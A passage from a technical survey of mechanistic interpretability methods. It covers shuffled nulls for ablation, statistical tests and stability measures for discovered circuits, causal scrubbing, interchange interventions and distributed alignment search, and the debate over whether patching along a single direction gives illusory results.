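### Size-matched nulls

Kousar and Zia kept the component the same and varied the disturbance. Their null was a shuffled version of mean-ablation, which adds the same numbers to the stream in a different order. They used the same order for every image within a block and repeated the test with ten different orders. A block passes if mean-ablation does more damage than these shuffled versions.

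The smallest version of MambaVision has six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Ablated part | Mean-ablation | Shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Block L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Block L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

After correction for testing 12 blocks, L3B3 was the only block for which mean-ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled null. L2B4 would rank as the most important block in a standard analysis because mean-ablating it did the most damage, but the shuffled version of that ablation did slightly more damage.

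Ablating all the blocks of one type still had a clearly larger effect than the shuffled null. For these groups, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffled order for every block in a stage, because disturbances from different blocks can line up and reinforce each other. With a separate order for each block, the null for the attention group lowered the score by only 4.22 points, which would have exaggerated the contrast. They ran the same test on the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, and only one pair still interacted more strongly than its null.

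The number of orders also affected the results. In the largest version of the network, ablating each of three blocks appeared to do more damage than its null when the researchers used a single order, but none of the three effects remained significant when they used ten.

A block that fails this test may still contribute. The shuffling null adds noise to the stream but leaves the block's own output there, while mean-ablation removes the varying part of that output. Equal damage means only that losing the information hurts performance about as much as adding noise of the same size. The noise can do far more damage: in the first layer of DeiT-Small, one of the comparison networks, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and mean-ablation a drop of 1.4. Shuffling also matches the size of mean-ablation's disturbance but not its direction, so a block may pass because later layers are especially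 sensitive to that direction.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal hypothesis tests to whole circuits. They used zero-ablation and counterfactual replacement to test two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

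There were three strict tests:

- The circuit and the intact model should outscore each other about equally often.
- With the circuit removed, the remaining network's score should be unrelated to the intact model's.
- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

The built-in circuits passed all three tests, and the IOI circuit passed none. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, which is more likely with a small sample.

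An easier test compared the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output. At the thresholds Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The IOI circuit passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's connections. But a random circuit that omits a tenth of the connections will usually omit something the task needs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

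Removing the IOI circuit also did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. But under counterfactual replacement, removing the IOI circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

Later work also compares results against other kinds of null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit there, finding one in the trained network is poor evidence that the network learned a mechanism.

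### How much discovered circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a circuit search finds the same circuit when the data is resampled. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search each time, using gradients to estimate the effect of each activation replacement. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

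The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, changing only the replacement, from an average to a counterfactual activation, gave two circuits with an overlap of 0.571 for choosing a later year and 0.96 for subject-verb agreement. On the IOI task, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an overlap of 0.071 with the most typical circuit.

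The IOI circuits disagreed with the intact model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were already poor accounts of the behaviour. They were also so small that a single differing connection changes the overlap considerably. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an overlap of only 0.75.

A researcher who runs each ablation directly avoids some of this instability. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The gradient estimates were much noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

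Several groups have since tried to make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a less variable search method and recommends a separate search for each sentence template, because different templates use different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reaches an average overlap of 0.973 across random seeds in image classification. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts connections by how often they recur under different settings, and *CircuitKIT* repeats its search on three samples by default. However, a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would have an overlap of 1, so stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct.

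Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They used common words to extract some circuits and rare words to extract others. The circuits looked different, but their connections worked across word types, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model.

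*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the whole method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it is in late layers. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they succeeded on was barely above chance. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time, but agreement remained low among larger and more accurate circuits. Even so, among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs of discovered circuits led to conflicting conclusions, compared with 42% of random pairs.

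### Why controls do not identify a head's job

Induction heads are supposed to perform tasks like Huang's copying task. Yet Huang's top five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) include none of the four that Wang and colleagues labelled induction heads. Backups may hide the induction heads' contribution, or the early heads may supply something that every later computation depends on. The controls show that the five heads have unusually large effects, and Huang does not claim that they compute induction.

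Better controls could show that an ablation's effect is larger than expected and specific to the task, but the name mover heads and the S-inhibition heads could both have such an effect, so the controls would not distinguish them. To do that, the researcher has to change the information a head carries and predict which name the model will then produce.

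## Tests of what a component computes

If head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name to the output, its output on one sentence whose answer is "John" should work equally well in any other sentence with that answer. Its output on a sentence whose answer is "Sarah", inserted into a "John" sentence, should push the model towards "Sarah". Mean-ablation can't test either prediction, because the average output doesn't encode any particular name.

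### Swaps that should change nothing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* built a general test from predictions of the first kind. Take the hypothesis that the only thing the model uses in head 9.9's output at the last token is which name is the indirect object. Causal scrubbing would test it like this:

1. Draw a reference sentence, such as the one about the apple, where the answer is "John".
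2. List every sentence that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Here that means every sentence in the dataset with "John" as the answer, whatever the other name, the place or the order of the names.
3. Draw one of these at random, run the model on it and record head 9.9's output.
4. Run the model on the reference sentence with the recorded output in place of the head's own.
5. Repeat with many reference sentences and compare the average score with the intact model's.

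If the hypothesis is right, the score should not change. But if the head also signals whether the name came first or second, and a later head relies on this signal, the score falls because about half of the drawn sentences have the names in the other order. Mean-ablating the head would lower the score in both cases.

A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps. It might also include the claim that where head 9.9 attends depends only on the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The researcher can then take that signal from another sentence that should produce the same signal, and take everything else that affects the head's attention from any sentence. The algorithm works backwards from the output to the input and makes all the permitted swaps in the same run.

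Components that the hypothesis calls irrelevant get their activations from a random input, not an average. (The objections to averages that Gao and colleagues answered come from this work.) Resampling can expose a component that an average hides. Suppose a head's activation b is +1 when answer A is right and −1 when B is right, and let s be the same signal held elsewhere in the network. A backup adds (1 − |b|)·s, so the output is

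$$b + (1 - |b|)\,s$$

In the intact model, |b| is 1, so the backup adds nothing and the head supplies the whole answer. Mean-ablation replaces b with its mean, 0, which switches the backup on. The output is still s, so the head looks irrelevant. Resampling replaces b with +1 or −1 at random, which keeps the backup off, and the model gets half of the prompts wrong.

A pass on the five-step test means little by itself. A head that does nothing would pass, since swapping its output never changes the model's behaviour. A negative name mover could pass too, because the test checks which differences between sentences matter in the head's output, not whether the head raises or lowers a name's score. One commenter on the post asked about adding swaps that should change the behaviour. An author replied that such a swap might take the model so far from its normal states that a correct hypothesis would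 fail.

### Is causal scrubbing too strict?

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of open and close brackets and starts with an open bracket, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Versions of this hypothesis with different amounts of detail recovered 72% to 88% of the model's performance. A simple account of induction in a two-layer language model recovered only 35%. That rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow through more pathways, for instance by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

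Another commenter worried, with some reason, that the method sets too high a standard for calling something a circuit. The test of the bracket hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so small inaccuracies could build up. The method also permits a swap only if two inputs match exactly on the feature in question. If a head tracks the proportion of open brackets, an input with 50% can't be swapped for one with 51%, though a sensible hypothesis would predict almost no difference. The researchers themselves call it inconsistent to be this strict about swaps and then accept hypotheses that score below 100%.

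One author later defended the low scores, writing that the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. The standard can be met, since another researcher reported that an explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic held up well. But the author who defended the scores also came to regret having thought they knew what the percentages meant. An 88% score does not mean that an explanation is 88% right. On the bracket task, 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is its loss on shuffled labels. A model that confident has a very high loss on shuffled labels, so a hypothesis that recovers 88% probably still leaves a loss hundreds of times the original.

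The method can be too lenient as well. Suppose two components add the same random error to the output, each with a variance of 1, so that their sum has a variance of 4. Under a hypothesis that the components are unrelated, scrubbing draws their values from different inputs, which lowers the variance to 2 and can make the scrubbed model perform better than it should. Leaving out the negative name movers also inflates the score, as it does for mean-ablated circuits.

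The main difficulties are writing the hypothesis down precisely and having enough computing power. The algorithm follows every path through the proposed explanation, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the explanation's size.

### Swaps that should change the answer

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) supplies the theory for predictions of the second kind. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a part always has the same effect on the network's output as changing the matching variable has on the algorithm's output. Researchers make these changes with interchange interventions, also called activation patching.

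Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one component holds the sum of the first two. The model gets 4 + 1 + 3 right, answering 8. The researcher runs it on 2 + 5 + 6, copies the component's activation and writes it into the first run. The claim predicts that the model will now add 7 to the 3 that is still there and answer 10. Other claims about the same component predict other answers:

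| What the component supplies to the answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| The first number only | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 |
| The second number only | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The total | 13 |
| Nothing | 8 |

The swap can be used to distinguish the first four claims, whereas mean-ablation would make the model worse under any of them. A wrong claim also rarely passes the swap test by chance. With digits drawn at random from 0 to 9, a component that supplied only the first number would give the predicted answer on the 10% of pairs whose inputs share their second number. A component that supplied nothing would give it on 6.7% of pairs.

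Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues call what it measures counterfactual faithfulness and recommend it for checking a hypothesis about a mechanism. Each swap takes only one or two extra runs of the model, but the researcher needs an algorithm specific enough to predict the new answer.

In this example, even a perfect score would not show whether the component holds the sum or the two numbers separately. If it held the 4 and the 1 and a later layer added them, the swap would still give 10. To find out, the researcher would have to check whether the component's activation is the same for 4 + 1 as for 3 + 2.

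A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the partial sum may be somewhere else or spread over several components. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers who test the wrong matches between algorithm and network can miss structure that is there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reduces the guesswork. Without changing the model's weights, it uses gradient descent to find one or more directions in the activations such that swapping only the activations along them gives the predicted answers.

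In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to look for the indirect object's name in the attention heads of GPT-2 small's layer 9. Leaving out head 9.9 hurt the result more than leaving out any other head, but swapping within head 9.9 alone gave 0% accuracy. They needed up to 11 of the 12 heads to get close to the layer's best score.

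I don't think this result refutes the claim that head 9.9 copies the name, because the accuracy counts only swaps that change the model's answer. If several name movers copy the name, swapping one of them could shift the logit difference substantially without changing the answer. The result is, however, evidence against the claim that head 9.9 alone determines which name the model outputs.

### Moving a head's activation between prompts

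In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied a swap test to heads that had already passed several weaker tests. The study covered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its most detailed example is time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, where the model must give the time some hours before or after a given time.

Zero-ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. A simple probe on the heads' outputs could classify prompts by task. Quirke then restored the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions, which repaired 0.82 of the ablation damage. Restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 0.06. The head seems to act while the model reads the question, so a researcher might well conclude that it selects the operation,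 addition or subtraction.

If a component represents which operation to perform, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add. In Quirke's test, this swap raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But that increase is weak evidence that the component represents the operation, because the log-probability rose by 1.338 when Quirke moved activations between prompts that asked for the same operation in different surface forms. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, along with the plausible ones.

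The control accounts for the whole effect, so the experiment does not support the claim that this head selects the operation. The head more likely carries general information from the prompt. It is in the model's first layer, where the only input is the token vectors, so it receives little information beyond which words are present.

The study used zero-ablation, so restoring a head's activation in the repair test also restores its constant part. That part carries no information about the operation but could account for most of the 0.82. Starting from a mean-ablated head would remove this ambiguity. The swap between prompts involves no ablation, so its result doesn't depend on the choice between zero and the mean.

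In Quirke's other examples, activations from the prompt could also largely repair the damage from ablating eight heads or sets of heads, but none of the eight passed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect on the source answer (+0.001 for a Mistral head linked to dates), one lowered it by 0.21, and others moved it no more than the controls did.

The heads may still carry a transferable signal despite these failures. The target prompt contains its own instruction to subtract, which every other head can read, so one head's activation may be too weak to override it. Quirke tested whether the method can detect a transferable signal at all. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector had no effect on a prompt with an explicit instruction to the contrary. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract,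 a similar intervention did override the instruction, raising the success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. This worked in one of three training runs, and the other two never formed a compact signal to move.

The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task, and the main transfer results lack a complete set of confidence intervals. These results concern only selected attention heads, so MLP layers or larger groups of heads might still carry out the operation. The transfer test took one to two hours of GPU time per combination.

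### Patching along a single direction

Swapping a head's whole output changes everything on which the two prompts differ. Patching along one direction in the activation is meant to change only the feature under study. If v is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a(x) + \left(v\cdot a(x') - v\cdot a(x)\right)v$$

where x is the original input and x′ is the source. This is closer to Woodward's surgical intervention than any ablation of a whole head, but it brings a problem of its own.

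Makelov and colleagues' toy network copies its input using three hidden units with outgoing weights of 0, 2 and 1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) on an input of 5. Patching from 5 into 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit alone would also give 5, but this patch left that unit unchanged. It used the difference in the first unit's values to activate the second unit, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

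Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads pass the name movers a signal for whether to avoid the first or the second name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying this signal, both in the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, which plays little part in the IOI circuit, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference when they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

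| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the single direction seems to carry nearly half of the signal, but patching the whole layer slightly helps the model choose the right name. In the residual stream, where "later weights" means the ones that guide the name movers' attention, all three patches agree. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the method can find an effective direction even in untrained weights.

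Comparing the direction with the whole component is therefore an easy and useful check. It isn't decisive, because the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such a direction in practically every MLP layer between two communicating components.

### The reply and later work

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and a patch that uses this variation is not suspicious. They also argue that faithful directions fail the test of removing the ignored part. In the toy network, they remove this part from the third unit's direction and patch from 5 into 1 along what is left, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

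That calculation depends on whether the shortened direction is stretched back to length one. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which amounts to stretching it. They say that stretching would make the problem worse, but in this network it brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because with a single output, only one direction can affect the output through the later weights. So the toy network can't show whether the test works, and the argument has to rest on the measurements on GPT-2 small.

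Their criticism of those measurements is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first point, arguing that a component which consistently shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

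Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which the earlier study looked for directions that change a remembered fact. That study trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so success might show only that some direction can force that one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

The two groups agree more than their language suggests, since neither would say that GPT-2 small stores the name-order signal in the layer 8 MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for this signal, they got an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

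Grant and colleagues later argued that whether such a patch does harm depends on the claim being made. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay off on every test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushes the network outside its usual states. Disabling these pathways shows which interventions had succeeded because of them.

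On a task that requires "he" or "she", most of DAS's successful interventions worked through the planted pathways, and 81% to 100% did so whenever the pathways pushed individual units out of their normal range. Checking whether the patched activation looked natural did not help identify these cases on this task, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful interventions.

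Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They forced each later unit back into its normal range for the answer in question and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The check identified the false successes well when individual units left their normal range, but poorly when every unit stayed within range and only the combination was unusual.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range, which suggests that the problem is rarer in practice than the planted pathways might imply. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS could still change the verb the model chose when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that normally carry the signal, and about 30% of those successes depended on out-of-range activity. The true rates could be higher in all of these models, since the check would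 miss most pathways that use ordinary values in unusual combinations.
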